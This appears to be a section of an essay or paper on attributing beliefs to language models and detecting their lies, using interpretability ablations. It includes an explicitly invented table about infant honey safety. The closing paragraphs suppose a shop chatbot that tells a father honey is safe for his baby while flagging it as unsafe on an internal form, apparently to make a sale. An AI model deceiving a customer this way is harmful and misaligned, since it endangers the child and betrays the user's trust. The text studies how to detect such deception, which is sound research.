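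Each new setting an evaluator tries rules out some lists of shortcuts, but a longer list could always produce the same behaviour. If one shortcut connects "baby" with "honey", another could deal with grandmothers. Smith and colleagues consider the limiting case, a table of stored answers like Block's machine. Some of the answers might look like lies, but nothing inside the table connects them, so no detector that examined its internals could learn from some of them to find the rest.

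Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for a piece behind it. Its opponent may learn to expect them. Yet the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves each time. Smith and colleagues use the program to show that a real pattern in behaviour need not have a cause specific to that pattern. They don't think language models work in exactly this way.

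Neither the table nor the chess program has a recurring state for the pattern, but the program has a general skill that can handle positions nobody has prepared it for. An evaluator who finds no common state therefore still doesn't know whether the system uses a skill or a list. Its behaviour in new cases gives her some evidence, and she can get more by interfering with one mechanism and observing what happens elsewhere.

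### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a model believes that honey is unsafe for babies under one. She tests it under five elicitation conditions:

- a direct question, where the model has to say from what age children can eat honey, and picks one of two ages;
- a true-or-false judgement, with negated statements included;
- an inference, where the model reads a recipe and says whether a baby can eat the result;
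- an action, where the model orders lunch for a nine-month-old and picks one of two dishes;
- a challenge, where a user says that honey must be safe because her grandmother gave it to all her babies, and the model has to agree or disagree.

There are two possible answers each time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The evaluator then looks for the mechanism the model uses to answer the direct question, disables it, and repeats all five tests. She then asks the direct question again and tells the model to check its answer however it likes.

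Suppose she does this with three models, A, B and C, which do equally well before she interferes with them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | All three, intact | A, disabled | B, disabled | C, disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 96 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| True or false | 95 | 55 | 94 | 95 |
| Inference | 92 | 55 | 90 | 91 |
| Action | 90 | 54 | 88 | 89 |
| Challenge | 88 | 54 | 86 | 87 |
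| Direct question, with a check | 97 | 53 | 89 | 54 |

Because guessing already gives 50%, the raw drop understates the damage. A better measure is the share of the model's above-chance success that it loses:

loss = (intact − disabled) / (intact − 50)

For true-or-false judgements, model A's loss is (95 − 55)/(95 − 50) = 40/45, or 89%, and model B's is 1/45, or 2%.

Model A loses at least 88% in every condition, although the evaluator found the mechanism using only direct questions. This is evidence that a single state is behind all five performances, provided that A still answers questions about other baby foods correctly. If it doesn't, she may have disabled something more general, such as the ability to understand questions about children. She should also try changing the state without removing it, so that it represents honey as safe. If A then gives the opposite answer in all five conditions,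 she is less likely to have just damaged several neighbouring mechanisms.

Models B and C lose almost their entire score on the direct question but about 5% or less in the other conditions, so neither relies on this mechanism for everything. Only the last row gives her a good reason to treat them differently. When B checks its answer, it rejects the statement that a nine-month-old can eat honey and corrects itself, which brings its score back up to 89%. C rejects the same statement and then repeats its wrong answer. B's subskills can therefore correct one another, while C's appear to be unrelated. This ability to correct one another earlier seemed to be part of what makes several subskills one skill.

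This difference would mean less if C never corrected itself about anything, so the evaluator should give C the same chance to correct itself on another subject where it makes mistakes. She should also repeat the experiment with mechanisms found in the other four conditions, since B might have one mechanism for direct questions and another for everything else. A small loss can also mislead her, because a spare mechanism may have taken over.

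She can then word her attributions according to what she found:

| Model | What she can say | What she can't yet say |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It believes that honey is unsafe for babies under one, and one internal state supports this belief in all five conditions tested." | That the state does the same work in long conversations or role-play |
| B | "It believes that honey is unsafe for babies under one. It uses more than one mechanism, and can correct a wrong answer when it checks." | That a probe of one mechanism shows what the model will do when it uses another |
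| C | "It usually answers correctly in these five conditions." | That it has one belief about honey, which it would use in a new kind of task |

The wording for A and B is too strong if they have only accepted the claim without believing it, for instance because their instructions tell them to be careful with babies' food. To rule this out, the evaluator can ask each model for its honest estimate of the risk in a setting where caution has no benefit, such as a quiz with a penalty for overstating dangers. She can also show each model good evidence that a particular product is safe. A model that believes the claim should take the evidence into account, while one that has only accepted it might keep treating the product as unsafe as long as its task calls for caution.

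None of these tests took place in the honey company's shop, where the chatbot has a reason to say something false. Suppose the chatbot also fills in an order form that only the warehouse sees, with a box to tick if a product is unsafe for anyone in the household. If it tells the father that honey is fine but regularly ticks the box, its action contradicts its words, the kind of evidence Smith and colleagues find most convincing. If the chatbot is model A, the evaluator can disable the same mechanism in the shop. If the ticks then become random, they depended on the state that supported the belief elsewhere, and she can say that the chatbot told the father something it believed to be false.

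To call this a lie, she must also show that the chatbot meant the father to believe it. She could compare conversations in which he can buy honey with others in which it is out of stock. If the false reassurance appears only when honey is in stock, the chatbot was probably trying to persuade him. With model B, she would first have to find out which of its mechanisms controls the ticks. With model C, correct answers in the five tests wouldn't show that it believed anything about honey in the shop, so she should report the false statement and the ticked box without calling the statement a lie.
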